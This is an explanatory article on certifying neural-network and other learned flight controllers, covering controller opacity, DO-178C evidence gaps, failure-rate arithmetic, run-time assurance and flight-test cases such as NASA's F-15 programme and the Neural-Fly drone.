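# Black-box and grey-box learned controllers in aerospace: why opacity raises the need for external bounds

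## Learned flight controllers and how aircraft are shown to be safe

A learned controller steers an aircraft or spacecraft using a control law that came, wholly or partly, from training instead of from equations an engineer wrote. Most learned controllers are neural networks. They can fit nonlinear behaviour that engineers find laborious to model by hand, and some can adapt when the aircraft changes, for instance after damage. They are harder to get approved because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies civil aircraft in the United States, relies on methods that assume a designer can explain every aspect of a design. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* acknowledges that such explanations do not readily extend to AI. Engineers call a controller black-box when a safety argument can use only its inputs and outputs, and grey-box when they also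 know some of its structure, limits or development history.

A small neural network might command the pitch (how far the nose points up or down) of a passenger jet on final approach. At 70 metres per second on a three-degree slope, the jet sinks at about 3.7 metres per second, so it touches down roughly eight seconds after passing a height of 30 metres. If the network issues 100 commands a second, it issues about 800 in that time, and a short run of wrong ones could drive the nose into the runway.

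Even if the network has landed the jet without fault several thousand times in a simulator, the approving engineer still needs to know how it might behave in conditions the tests left out. An untested combination of speed, attitude and gust might produce a nose-down command, or a sensor might stick. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* lists rare weather, unusual equipment failures and incomplete sensor data among the conditions that may change a model's behaviour, and a developer has to establish where the model's limits lie. The engineer also needs to know how bad the worst outcome is, since that determines how much proof the developer must provide, and whether anything else on the aircraft would catch a wrong command in time.

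### The control loop and the network inside it

Engineers call the system being controlled the plant, which here is the aircraft with its actuators. Its state is the list of numbers that describe its motion at one instant, such as speed, height and attitude. Sensors measure the state, the controller turns the readings into a command, and the actuators move the control surfaces. The main surface for pitch is the elevator, a hinged panel on the tail. Moving the surfaces changes the aircraft's state, and the cycle repeats.

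*Soft Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning for Fault Tolerant Flight Control* (2022) describes a controller for a simulated Cessna Citation 500 business jet. The aircraft model has ten state variables: three rotation rates, airspeed, two angles between the aircraft and the oncoming air, three attitude angles and height. The controller commands the deflections of the elevator, ailerons and rudder, and the control loop runs 100 times a second. The aircraft follows ẋ = F(x, u), where x is the state, ẋ its rate of change and u the command, and the controller is a function u = π(x). Each command alters the next reading, so the error from a slightly wrong command may correct itself a moment later or start a drift. An engineer cannot tell which will happen by examining the controller apart from the aircraft.

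A network small enough to check by hand shows what π does. Let it take the pitch error e (desired minus measured pitch, in degrees) and the pitch rate q (degrees per second, positive when the nose is rising), and produce a nose-up elevator command u in degrees:

h₁ = max(0, 0.8e − 0.5q + 0.1)

h₂ = max(0, −0.6e + 0.9q + 0.2)

u = 1.5h₁ − 1.1h₂

The values h₁ and h₂ are the outputs of two hidden units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs, adds a constant, and outputs the result, or zero if the result is negative. With e = 2 and q = 1, the first unit outputs 1.2, the second outputs 0, and the command is 1.8 degrees. When q rises to 2, the second unit switches on, so h₁ is 0.7, h₂ is 0.8, and the command drops to 0.17 degrees. If the second unit had stayed off, the command would have been 1.05 degrees. This switching changes the slope of the network's response, which lets it fit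 complicated behaviour.

Eight numbers determine everything this network does, while a network with the Citation's ten inputs and three outputs, and two hidden layers of 64 units, has 5,059. In a simple hand-designed law such as u = 0.9e − 0.6q, a reader can tell what each number is for. The 0.9 sets how strongly the controller pulls the nose towards the target, and the 0.6 sets how strongly it damps the motion. It is usually impossible to say what a single weight in the larger network is for. How much this matters depends on what else the engineer knows about the controller.

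### Where the weights come from

In supervised learning, developers collect examples of states xᵢ with the right commands uᵢ, perhaps from a skilled pilot or an existing controller. An algorithm then adjusts the weights, step by small step, to shrink the average squared gap between the network's output and the right answer:

L = (1/N) Σ |π(xᵢ) − uᵢ|²

*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, 2019) examines a related kind of network, which recommends manoeuvres. ACAS X, a family of aircraft collision avoidance systems, stores its decision logic in a large numeric table that a neural network can replace. The table gives a correct answer for every entry, which makes it nearly ideal training data. Even so, Julian argues that simulating a finite number of encounters cannot guarantee that the network will perform correctly in all encounters.

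In reinforcement learning, developers write a reward, a score for each moment of flight, instead of supplying correct answers. For the landing network, the reward might subtract points for pitch error and abrupt elevator movement, and many more for a hard touchdown. The network flies in a simulator, and an algorithm adjusts its weights to increase the expected total reward, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) describes a common version that trains two networks together over thousands to millions of simulated interactions. One network, the actor, produces the commands, and the other, the critic, estimates the reward to come. The developers therefore specify what counts as good flying, but not what the network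 should do in any particular state.

The result also depends on the simulator. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a training environment that confused two frames of reference for acceleration, one fixed to the ground and the other to the aircraft. The error added a false term that opposed every turn and made turning about twice as hard as in reality. The team discovered it only after successful flights with a real aircraft. They kept the controller so that their results stayed comparable, and took the episode as evidence of robustness. That is a fair reading, but an engineer deciding whether to approve the controller might also be concerned that successful flights had not revealed the error in the training environment.

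### Frozen models and models that learn in flight

Most developers stop training before the aircraft takes off. The weights then stay fixed, and on suitable hardware the same input always gives the same output. The FAA calls this "learned" AI and treats each new version as a new item to approve. "Learning" AI keeps changing in service, so there is no fixed version to approve and the safety case has to cover the learning process itself. The FAA regards that as a matter for research.

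In-flight learning predates the current interest in AI. *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (Emami, Castaldi and colleagues, 2026) describes a programme that NASA and Boeing ran from 1999 to 2009 with a modified F-15B fighter. The first flights carried networks trained beforehand to estimate how the aircraft responds to its controls. From 2003 the networks updated those estimates in flight, although the flight controls did not make full use of them. Flights from 2006 added a network that learned in the air and fed directly into the commands. It notably improved pitch performance with structural damage. With control surface faults, pitch performance improved slightly, but the aircraft occasionally oscillated in roll, and the pilot's corrections added to the motion. By the end of the programme, changes to the learning rules had brought much better results.

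Konatala, Milz and colleagues (2024), in *Flight Testing Reinforcement-Learning-Based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws*, report a more recent campaign, in which a reinforcement-learning controller flew a Cessna Citation II with no prior model of the aircraft and no earlier training. The controller fitted a simple local model as it flew, and was not a neural network. For the first 20 to 25 seconds it only gathered data; then it closed the loop and followed pitch or roll commands. Five of the 21 trials failed, all among the first ten, when the controller learned first and then flew with fixed parameters, and the team was still working out how long the learning phase had to be. The eleven later trials, with learning running throughout, all met the specification. In both failed pitch trials the controller had learned a model with inverted parameters, and in one of them its commands were inverted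 too. This happened at about 3,600 metres, whereas the jet in the landing example is only 30 metres above the ground.

Standards writers have begun with the easier case, frozen models from supervised learning. The first version of ARP6983/ED-324, a draft industry standard for machine learning in aircraft, will cover only these models, according to a glossary from The Air Current, an aviation news outlet. It would exclude a network trained by reinforcement learning, even if the network were frozen. The European regulator, EASA (2026), has released for comment a proposed third issue of its AI concept paper, which does address reinforcement learning.

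### How bad a failure is, and how much proof it requires

Civil aviation classifies failures by their effect on the aircraft and the people in it. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance for large transport aeroplanes, defines five classes of "failure condition" and gives each an allowable average probability per flight hour. The last column below adds the design assurance level (DAL) for each class, which indicates how rigorously the system is developed.

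| Failure condition | Typical effect | Allowable probability per flight hour | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple fatalities, usually with loss of the aeroplane | Order of 10⁻⁹ or less | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | Order of 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin or rise in crew workload; possibly injuries | Order of 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
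| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin; slightly more work for the crew | Order of 10⁻³ or less, with no calculation required | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No requirement | E |

The figure of one in a billion for catastrophic failures goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, which gave a ceiling of one per ten million flight hours for all system causes combined. They then assumed that an aircraft has at most a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions and divided the ceiling equally among them, so each condition has a limit of one per billion flight hours. A separate rule requires that no single failure be catastrophic, however improbable it is.

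No developer can demonstrate such a figure by flying. A thousand aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take more than three centuries to log a billion hours. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues cite an estimate that autonomous control systems would need hundreds of billions of test hours.

A failure probability per hour is also hard to assign to software, including a frozen network. A pump or valve wears out at a rate engineers can measure, but a frozen network gives the same wrong command every time a particular input arises. Its failure rate depends on how often flights reach that input, which may be unknown. For complex systems, where exhaustive testing is impossible or impractical, the FAA therefore accepts development assurance, which is planned, systematic work to find and correct errors in requirements, design and implementation. The development assurance level (DAL) sets how rigorous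 that work must be, with more rigour required when the possible effect of an error is worse.

A failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing normally counts as catastrophic, so the landing network would start at level A unless another part of the aircraft kept its errors from reaching the elevator. Requirements are lower for smaller aircraft. For small drones, the FAA suggests that level D may be enough even for systems whose failure could cause loss of control, and it wants developers to gain experience with AI there first.

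Developers rely mainly on three industry documents to show that an aircraft is safe. ARP4754, from the standards body SAE, describes how to develop aircraft and their systems, including how to catch development errors and assign assurance levels. Its companion, ARP4761, provides the safety assessment methods engineers use to identify and classify failure conditions and check that the finished design meets its targets. DO-178C, from the standards body RTCA, covers airborne software and lists what developers must show at each level, including the links from requirements to code that a trained network breaks.

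### A bound outside the controller

Run-time assurance (RTA) can limit what a controller does without first explaining how it works. An assured mechanism monitors the aircraft in operation and overrides or corrects the primary controller, which normally flies the aircraft, when its commands would lead to danger. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) shows this as an ordinary control loop with an extra box between the controller and the aircraft. The box receives the measured state and the primary controller's command, then sends a command to the aircraft. If the primary controller's command is safe, the box passes it on unchanged.

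The primary controller can be a network or a person. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a turn of nearly 9 g over Arizona, and the F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, an RTA system that the US Air Force had begun fitting in 2014, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) points out that this system contains no machine learning.

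## Judging how opaque a controller is

The engineer assessing the landing network first needs to know which facts about its inner workings a safety argument may rely on. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* places the white box, whose inner workings engineers know in full, at the opposite end of the scale from the black box. For approval, that knowledge must also be solid enough to use in the safety argument. A proof that the network never commands more than five degrees of elevator supports the argument, but a developer's impression that it flies smoothly does not.

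Control engineers also use these colours in an older sense in system identification (modelling a plant from measurements). A white-box model comes from physical laws, a grey-box model keeps the physical equations but fits some of their coefficients to data, and a black-box model fits a general-purpose function to data. These labels describe how engineers built a model, not what a certifier can check. An autopilot derived entirely from physics is still a black box to the certifier if its supplier keeps the design secret.

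### Where the opacity comes from

Sometimes a controller is opaque only because its user lacks access to it. A drone maker, for example, may buy an off-the-shelf autopilot and never see its source code. In *ASTM F3269*, a paper on the industry standard of that name for run-time assurance, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues point out that manufacturers may be unable to produce the usual development evidence for such parts. In *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning*, Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer (2020) call these autopilots "non-pedigreed" and say that formally verifying them across many vehicles and uses is generally too expensive. The control law inside may be ordinary, and a contract that opens the supplier's records could remove much of the problem.

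Access to a network's weights does not help if nobody can work out its behaviour from them. The eight-number network in the landing example is easy to understand. Its two hidden units are each on or off, so there are four cases, each with a simple formula for the command. With both units on, for instance, u = 1.86e − 1.74q − 0.07. The larger network has 128 hidden units and therefore 2¹²⁸ conceivable on-off patterns, about 3 × 10³⁸. Most can never occur, but far too many remain for anyone to read through.

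A third difficulty is that the parameters are not linked to requirements, even in the eight-number network. When the nose is 2 degrees too high and falling at 2 degrees per second, both hidden units are off and the network's command is zero. The hand-designed law u = 0.9e − 0.6q would still command 0.6 degrees nose-down. Zero may be reasonable there, since the nose is already moving towards the target, but no requirement specifies it. According to EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023), the intended behaviour is contained in the data sets, which makes it harder for developers to link that behaviour to higher-level requirements or to show that the data are complete and correct. EASA treats careful data management as a substitute for the missing links.

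Finding out which of these problems a controller has is useful because a remedy for one doesn't fix the others. For example, supplier records won't make 5,059 weights comprehensible, and explaining the network's commands won't supply a requirement for them.

### Deterministic but hard to predict

A network with fixed weights gives the same output for the same input, so an investigator can replay a flight recording and reproduce the command that caused an incident. EASA warns that people often mistake the unpredictability of these models for a lack of determinism. A deterministic network can still give a surprising output for a new input, because the output depends on how the input relates to the training data.

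Running the network gives the command for one particular state, but it is hard to know the commands for all the states the aircraft might reach. A grid with only ten values for each of the Citation's ten state variables already has ten billion points, and the aircraft spends nearly all its time between them. With the hand-designed law, an engineer can fill those gaps by reasoning, because doubling the pitch error always doubles its share of the command, but a network has no such rule unless its developers build one in.

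Controllers that learn in flight are even harder to interpret, because their weights depend on what the aircraft has done since take-off. The same sensor reading can therefore produce different commands on different days.

### Grey-box designs and the claims they support

Developers can keep part of a controller readable, commonly by adding a learned correction to a classical control law. If the correction can never exceed, say, 2 degrees of elevator, an engineer can treat it as a disturbance of known size and check whether the classical law tolerates it. The engineer can also claim that the aircraft has an analysed law to fall back on when the correction is disconnected.

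A network can instead set the gains of a known control law, or the target that the law follows. If the gains stay within a range, engineers can check that the law is stable across that range, but they need to analyse rapid gain changes separately. If the network sets the target, engineers can show that the aircraft will follow any target that changes slowly enough. They cannot show that the target is sensible, so the aircraft could still follow it into the ground.

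NASA's F-15 programme, which ended in 2009, had features of both designs. Burken, Hanson and colleagues, in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, describe the later version that learned in flight. The pilot's stick movement went into a reference model, a formula for how the aircraft ought to respond. A simplified model of the aircraft, run backwards, then gave the surface movements needed to produce that response. Conventional feedback corrected the remaining error according to its size, its accumulated total and its rate of change. The network added one more correction:

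U = WᵀB

Here B is a list of inputs, such as sensor readings and commands, and W holds the weights, which changed in flight according to

dW/dt = −G(ZB + L|Z|W)

where Z is an error signal, G sets the speed of learning, and L restrains the growth of the weights. A mathematical proof guaranteed that the weights and the tracking error would stay bounded.

Bosworth explains in *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* that the team had simplified the network to essentially a weighted sum of its inputs. Some inputs were signals the conventional feedback already used. If the feedback multiplies such a signal *e* by *K* and the network adds *w* times *e*, the total is (*K* + *w*)*e*, so the network was in effect adjusting the gains of a known law. At any instant, engineers could write down the law the aircraft was flying and calculate how close the aircraft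 was to instability.

The team used this to measure how much adaptation helped. They made the aircraft less stable by altering how its canards, the small surfaces ahead of the wing, responded to the angle of attack. At one severe setting, the pitch loop could have lost about 18 per cent of its gain before going unstable without adaptation, and about 44 per cent with it. Bosworth got these figures by holding the network's weights at their average values over a test manoeuvre, but in flight the weights did not reliably settle. When the pilot repeated the manoeuvre, one weight ran to its preset limit. The continuing adaptation kept raising the loop gain, which reduced the margin against oscillation at higher frequencies. The measured margins were real, but an engineer could not assume that they would still hold after a few more manoeuvres.

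A worse problem appeared when a stabilator, one of the two moving tail surfaces, was jammed. Pilots' average handling rating for precise formation flying was 4 without adaptation and 5 with it, on the Cooper-Harper scale, where 1 is best and 10 is worst. Burken and colleagues traced much of the trouble to one network input, the output of the conventional feedback. This input came from the same errors as the learning signal Z, so its weight tended to grow in one direction and act like an ever-higher gain. Delays of 50 to 60 milliseconds between the computers helped turn that gain into oscillation. After the team removed the input and made several other changes, the average rating improved to 3. In a banking test, the largest roll-rate error was about 7 degrees per second, compared with about 14 without adaptation.

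The proof that the error was bounded did not rule out the oscillations, because a bounded error can still be large. The readable structure was more useful because it let engineers trace the oscillations to a single input, which would have been much harder with thousands of weights.

The pilot ratings are limited evidence, and Burken and colleagues acknowledge that a definitive rating would need more data. Bomben, Smolka and colleagues report in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* that two pilots judged the earlier version differently with the stabilator jammed 2 degrees from its normal position. With the network on, one pilot's rating for precise tracking improved from 3 to 2, while the other's worsened from 3 to 4 in pitch and to 7 in roll.

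### Limits on output and sensitivity

The F-15 also limited its network's commands. The network ran on a single research computer, so a fault might have sent a violent command to the control surfaces. Bomben and colleagues describe a "floating limiter" that let the network's command move freely inside a window. The window drifted slowly after the command, to allow the large, gradual corrections a damaged aircraft needs. If a command ran ahead of the window, the limiter slowed it to the window's pace. If the command stayed at the edge for long, or crossed an outer boundary, the research system disconnected. Engineers therefore didn't need to know anything about the network's weights to say how far and how fast a faulty command could move.

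Other limits apply to a network's sensitivity, meaning how much its output can change when its input changes a little. A network has sensitivity limit K if, for any two states x and y,

|π(x) − π(y)| ≤ K|x − y|

Mathematicians call K a Lipschitz constant. In the eight-number network, the formula with both hidden units on is the steepest of the four, and its slope gives K = √(1.86² + 1.74²), or about 2.55. With K known, a test at one state also limits what the command can be at nearby states. If the test shows a command of 1.8 degrees, then the command lies between about 1.5 and 2.1 degrees at any state within 0.1 of the tested one, where distance combines error in degrees and pitch rate in degrees per second.

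In a large network, checking every formula is impractical, but multiplying together the most that each layer can stretch its input gives a safe overestimate of the network's sensitivity. For the small network this comes to 2.61, close to the true value, though in deep networks the overestimate can be very loose. Developers can also impose a limit during training by rescaling any layer that stretches its input too much, a technique called spectral normalisation. A sensitivity limit rules out sudden jumps in the command between neighbouring states, but it does not make the command correct, since a network that always commanded full nose-down would have a sensitivity limit of zero.

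### Learned features with a simple adaptive layer

O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, combined a sensitivity limit with a small adaptive layer on a 2.6-kilogram quadrotor drone. They wanted the drone to hold its path in wind, which pushes on it in ways that depend both on the wind and on the drone's own motion. Their controller separates the two:

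f ≈ φ(x)a

The unmodelled force f is the product of a neural network φ, which depends on the drone's state, and a list a of 12 coefficients, which depend on the wind. The team trained φ beforehand with spectral normalisation and then froze it, so only the 12 coefficients change in flight. The controller subtracts the estimated wind force from an otherwise conventional control law.

Training used 12 minutes of flight data, two minutes in each of six steady winds of up to 6.1 metres per second. During training, a second network predicted from the output of φ which wind the data came from, and the algorithm penalised φ when the prediction was accurate. This shifted the information about the wind into the coefficients, which the controller can adapt. Similar wind speeds produced similar coefficients, so an engineer can monitor and interpret them.

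The team flew the drone around a figure of eight in a wind tunnel. The table gives the drone's average distance from its intended path, in centimetres, for four of the controllers they compared. Every test except those in calm air used winds stronger than any in the training data.

| Controller | Calm air | 12.1 m/s | Varying, about 6 to 11 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional nonlinear law | 10.8 | 21.6 | 28.2 |
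| Adaptive layer without learned features | 5.0 | 11.2 | 12.1 |
| Features learned on a different drone | 3.4 | 9.4 | 8.0 |
| Features learned on the same drone | 2.9 | 8.7 | 6.9 |

In the strongest steady wind, the adaptive layer without any neural network removed about 10 centimetres of error, and the learned features removed another 2.5 centimetres. The features mattered more in the varying wind, where they cut the remaining error by over 40 per cent. Most of the improvement over the conventional law thus came from the adaptive layer, which is the part of the design that engineers can analyse most easily.

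O'Connell and colleagues also proved that the position error shrinks exponentially until it is no larger than the greatest value over time of

C₁|d| + C₂|ε| + C₃(λ|a| + |da/dt|)

Here d is the part of the wind force that the features cannot represent, ε is measurement noise, and da/dt is how fast the wind's coefficients change. The setting λ continually pulls the estimated coefficients towards zero, and C₁, C₂ and C₃ are constants that depend on the design. A certifier can see from this that poor features, noisy sensors or a fast-changing wind make the error grow. The theorem does not give the size of d in an untested wind, so it provides the form of a guarantee but no numerical value. It also assumes that the motors deliver the force the control law commands, and the team left behaviour near the motors' limits to later research.

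### Placing a controller on the scale

The questions below, taken in order, place a controller on the scale from black to white.

| Question | If no | If yes |
|---|---|---|
| Can the certifier see enough of the design and its records to check claims about the inside? | Black-box | Continue |
| Is some part of the control law, or some limit on it, firm enough to use in the safety argument? | Black-box | At least grey-box; continue |
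| Can an engineer work out from the logic what the controller will command in every state? | Grey-box | Continue |
| Does every part of the logic trace to a requirement? | Grey-box | White-box |

The landing network with 5,059 weights fails the second question if its developers have proved nothing about it, even if they publish every weight. The F-15 controller and Neural-Fly pass the second question but fail the third. The eight-number network reaches the last question.

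An answer may also hold for only part of the operational design domain (ODD), the stated range of conditions in which a learned component is meant to work. For example, engineers might have measured Neural-Fly's d only in a limited range of winds. In a wind stronger than those they tested, they would still know the structure but would lack the measured value of d on which the argument depends.

How opaque a controller is depends on who is judging it. Suppose a company sells a sealed autopilot built like Neural-Fly. The autopilot is a grey box to the company's engineers, who know the sensitivity limit, the adaptive law and the theorem, but a black box to a certifier who receives only the unit and a description of its connections. Under EASA's guidance for machine learning, organisations should make safety-related AI systems auditable by outside parties, especially the approving authorities.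 Opening the records can also help the developer. Nagarajan and colleagues cite earlier work on light-aircraft autopilots suggesting that an applicant need not treat the primary controller wholly as a black box and can claim partial credit for development work already done.

Treating a grey controller as black can still make sense. Lazarus and colleagues regard a controller as a black box when the safety mechanism around it cannot predict what it will do in a specific situation. A safety argument built on that assumption doesn't depend on the controller's internals, so it should still hold after the weights change, provided the mechanism can handle any command. An argument that relies on a sensitivity limit needs a fresh check after each retraining. The drawback of treating the controller as black is that the mechanism has to allow for the worst command available, which may make it step in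 earlier than it needs to.

### The human pilot as a black box

A sceptic might object that regulators already accept black-box controllers in the form of human pilots. No one can trace a pilot's decisions to requirements or derive them from the state of the brain, and *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations* lists a human controller as an example of a black box. If opacity does not disqualify a pilot, it is not obvious why it should count against a network.

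Tests provide weaker evidence about a learned controller than about a pilot, which limits the usual argument that pilots are opaque too but are still licensed. Pilots pass examinations and flight tests, and airlines check them again at intervals. Examiners can learn a lot from a test because pilots resemble one another, and aviation has more than a century of experience of the mistakes people make and the exercises that reveal them. A pilot who has flared correctly in ten landings is very unlikely to push the nose down on the eleventh because the runway is an unusual colour. A network that takes its inputs from a camera might, and ten good landings would be little evidence about the risk. Pilots also differ enough that one can often catch another's error, which a second copy of a frozen network cannot do because it shares every error.

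EASA has raised the idea of "licensing" an AI agent as a possible safeguard when developers cannot open the black box far enough. A network could be examined and given restricted privileges at first. But a human's pass is informative because examiners have long experience with human candidates, and they would have to build up similar experience with each new kind of network. That could work for frequent errors, but failures as rare as one in a billion flight hours would take too much flying time to measure, as they would with any other test. EASA's proposed third issue of its concept paper also explores operations in which the human is remote or absent, so a pilot may not be there to help.

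The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, takes a stricter view. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that the association considers black-box systems unsuitable where people cannot understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. Taken literally, that standard would be hard for human pilots to meet too, although they can at least explain a decision afterwards, whether or not the explanation is accurate.

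Even licensed, experienced pilots sometimes need an external bound. By 2023, the F-16's ground-collision avoidance system had been credited with saving 13 pilots, all of whom had passed their tests. If the comparison with pilots is fair, it supports putting a similar mechanism around the network, which has no track record like theirs.

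## Finding which certification evidence is missing

After finding out how much of the landing network is open to inspection, the engineer compares the developer's evidence with what DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, requires. Some of the required evidence is easy to supply. The program that runs the network consists of short loops that multiply and add, which developers can review and test like any other code. The network performs almost the same operations for every input, so its worst-case running time is easier to establish than that of a program with many branches. Evidence about the weights is harder to supply because they determine what the program does, but most of DO-178C's methods examine code.

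### Tracing requirements to code

Under DO-178C, developers refine requirements in stages until a programmer can write code from them without further information. A high-level requirement might be that the landing controller shall bring the pitch error below 1 degree within three seconds. For the hand-designed law, the low-level requirement is the formula u = 0.9e − 0.6q. A reviewer can calculate whether that formula meets the three-second limit on a given aircraft, then check that the code matches the formula.

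Training replaces the middle step, so the weights don't trace to any requirements. If a developer declared the 5,059 weights to be the low-level requirements, the code would trace to them perfectly. But no reviewer could tell from reading the weights that they meet the three-second limit, so traceability would break between the limit and the weights instead.

SAE and EUROCAE, the European body that writes avionics standards, set up a joint committee on AI in 2019. Its first publication, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (AIR6988, 2021), compares existing standards for software, hardware and systems with the way developers typically build machine-learning components. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer report the committee's conclusion that traditional development assurance is not sufficient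 on its own. The three work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, companies that would have to produce the missing evidence.

### Full coverage from one test

Structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests have executed. DO-178C tests come from requirements, so unreached code indicates a missing test, a missing requirement or a function that no requirement calls for. At level C, the tests must execute every statement. At level B, they must also take every decision both ways. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage, which shows that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

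Consider a network with ten inputs, ten hidden units and one output. The units are ReLUs, the kind used in the eight-number network. A programmer might write it like this:

```
for each unit i from 1 to 10:
    s = b[i] + w[i,1]·x[1] + … + w[i,10]·x[10]
    if s > 0 then h[i] = s
    else h[i] = 0
u = v[1]·h[1] + … + v[10]·h[10]
```

A single test that switches some units on and leaves others off executes every statement and evaluates the decision as both true and false. The decision contains only one condition, so the same test also satisfies the level A measure.

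If the programmer writes out the ten decisions separately, two tests are enough. The tester picks an input x large enough that each unit's weighted inputs add up to more, in magnitude, than its constant b, then tests x and −x. Each unit's total, including b, changes sign between the tests, so every unit is on in one test and off in the other.

Ten units that can each be on or off have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns, and each pattern has its own formula for the command. With ten inputs, all 1,024 can occur unless some unit's weights are a linear combination of the others'. The two tests cover only two patterns, leaving 1,022 untested. Suppose units 1 and 2 can each add 4 degrees of nose-down elevator. If unit 1 is on only in the first test and unit 2 only in the second, neither test shows the 8 degrees they can add together.

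A tester could aim to cover patterns of active units instead of code. Within one pattern the command is a linear formula with 11 coefficients, so 11 well-placed tests determine it, and about 11,000 tests would cover the whole ten-unit network. This is practical for ten units but infeasible for the landing network's 128. Even for the small network, the tests would show which commands it gives but not whether those commands are right.

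### Unintended functions and robustness

In ordinary software, structural coverage is one of the main ways to find unintended functions. Programmers write each branch for a reason, so a branch that no requirement-based test reaches is suspicious. A neural network has no such branches because every input passes through the same few lines of code, so a network with random weights would achieve full coverage as easily as a well-trained one.

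Regulators do not all mean the same thing by "unintended behaviour". According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA has used it in meetings with industry for a model's output when the input lies outside the model's operational design domain (ODD). On that definition, a sudden nose-down command in ordinary approach conditions would count as an error in the intended behaviour. An engineer has to look for both and needs separate evidence about each.

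DO-178C also requires robustness tests, which feed the software abnormal inputs such as an impossible airspeed. Testers usually group inputs that the software should treat alike, then test one member of each group and the values around its edges. They can find those edges in the requirements or the code. In a neural network, the edges are the points where its units switch, which are set by training. Two inputs that an engineer would group together may fall on opposite sides of several of these points.

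Moving the network onto the aircraft can also change it. Developers usually train on powerful processors and then convert the model for a smaller onboard computer, which may store each weight with fewer digits. Small rounding differences can build up from layer to layer. DO-178C's tests on the target computer will catch a program that computes the stored network incorrectly, but someone must also show that the stored network still behaves like the trained one.

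These gaps are narrower at level D because DO-178C requires neither structural coverage nor tracing between code and low-level requirements there, and developers test mainly against the high-level requirements. The landing network starts at level A, where all of the gaps apply.

### How long testing alone would take

A developer who cannot supply this evidence might treat the controller as a black box and fly it until its record shows that it is reliable. Butler and Finelli at NASA showed why this fails for the most critical functions in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. The inputs that expose a fault arrive at random, so the failures look random over time and can reasonably be modeled with a constant failure rate.

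If failures occur at a rate of p per hour, the chance of flying T hours without one is

e^(−pT)

To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below p, the tester needs a run so long that a controller with rate p would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of getting through it:

e^(−pT) = 0.05, so T = ln(20)/p ≈ 3/p

The table applies this to the allowable rates for each level. The last column assumes a thousand aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year.

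| DAL | Rate p per hour | Failure-free hours needed | One aircraft flying non-stop | Fleet of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | About 340,000 years | 1,000 years |
| B | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | About 3,400 years | 10 years |
| C | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | About 34 years | 5 weeks |
| D | 10⁻³ | 3,000 | About 4 months | Less than a day |

One failure during the test raises the amount of testing required from 3/p to about 4.7/p. Retraining resets the count to zero, because new weights make a new controller. Black-box testing can therefore support a claim at level D and perhaps level C, but not at level A.

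Butler and Finelli also considered extrapolating from how a program improves as developers remove its bugs. They took failure data from six programs and generously assumed that the trend would continue perfectly. Even so, finding the last bug that had to be removed would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. The method suits networks even less, because retraining to correct one command may change many others, whereas a programmer can often fix one fault without changing the rest of the code.

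Faster-than-real-time simulation seems to make billions of hours of testing feasible. Butler and Finelli doubted it would help with flight controls, which handle ten or more inputs a second and tend to use all the computing power available. Computing has since become much cheaper. If 10,000 processors each simulated flight at 100 times real speed, they would log 3 billion hours in about four months.

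The weak point would then be the simulator. Simulated hours count as flight hours only if dangerous combinations of weather, faults and aircraft states occur as often as they do in reality, and if the simulator correctly models what follows. A mistake in the simulator affects all 3 billion hours and can easily go unnoticed, as the frame-of-reference error in the interception controller's training did. Simulation is still a good way to find failures, but a simulated record without failures is weak evidence for a failure rate of one in a billion.

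### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

EASA proposes learning assurance to replace the missing evidence. It covers the planned work that gives adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The trained component must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, handle inputs it has not seen (generalisation) and tolerate disturbed inputs (robustness).

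Engineers traditionally draw development as a V, with requirements refined down the left side and tests climbing back up the right. EASA adds a second V for learning, which makes a W. For a supervised version of the landing network, the added work would go roughly as follows:

1. The developers define the ODD, for instance approach speeds of 60 to 80 metres per second and gusts up to a stated strength. They give ranges and distributions for the network's inputs and trace them to the conditions in which the whole system must work.
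2. They collect examples, check that the commands attached to them are correct and that the set represents the ODD, and divide it into training, validation and test data.
3. They train the network and keep records that tie the finished model to its exact data and settings.
4. They measure its performance on the test data, state how much worse it could be on unseen inputs, and check that small input changes do not upset it.
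5. They convert it for the onboard computer, show that the conversion has not degraded it, and verify it again there.

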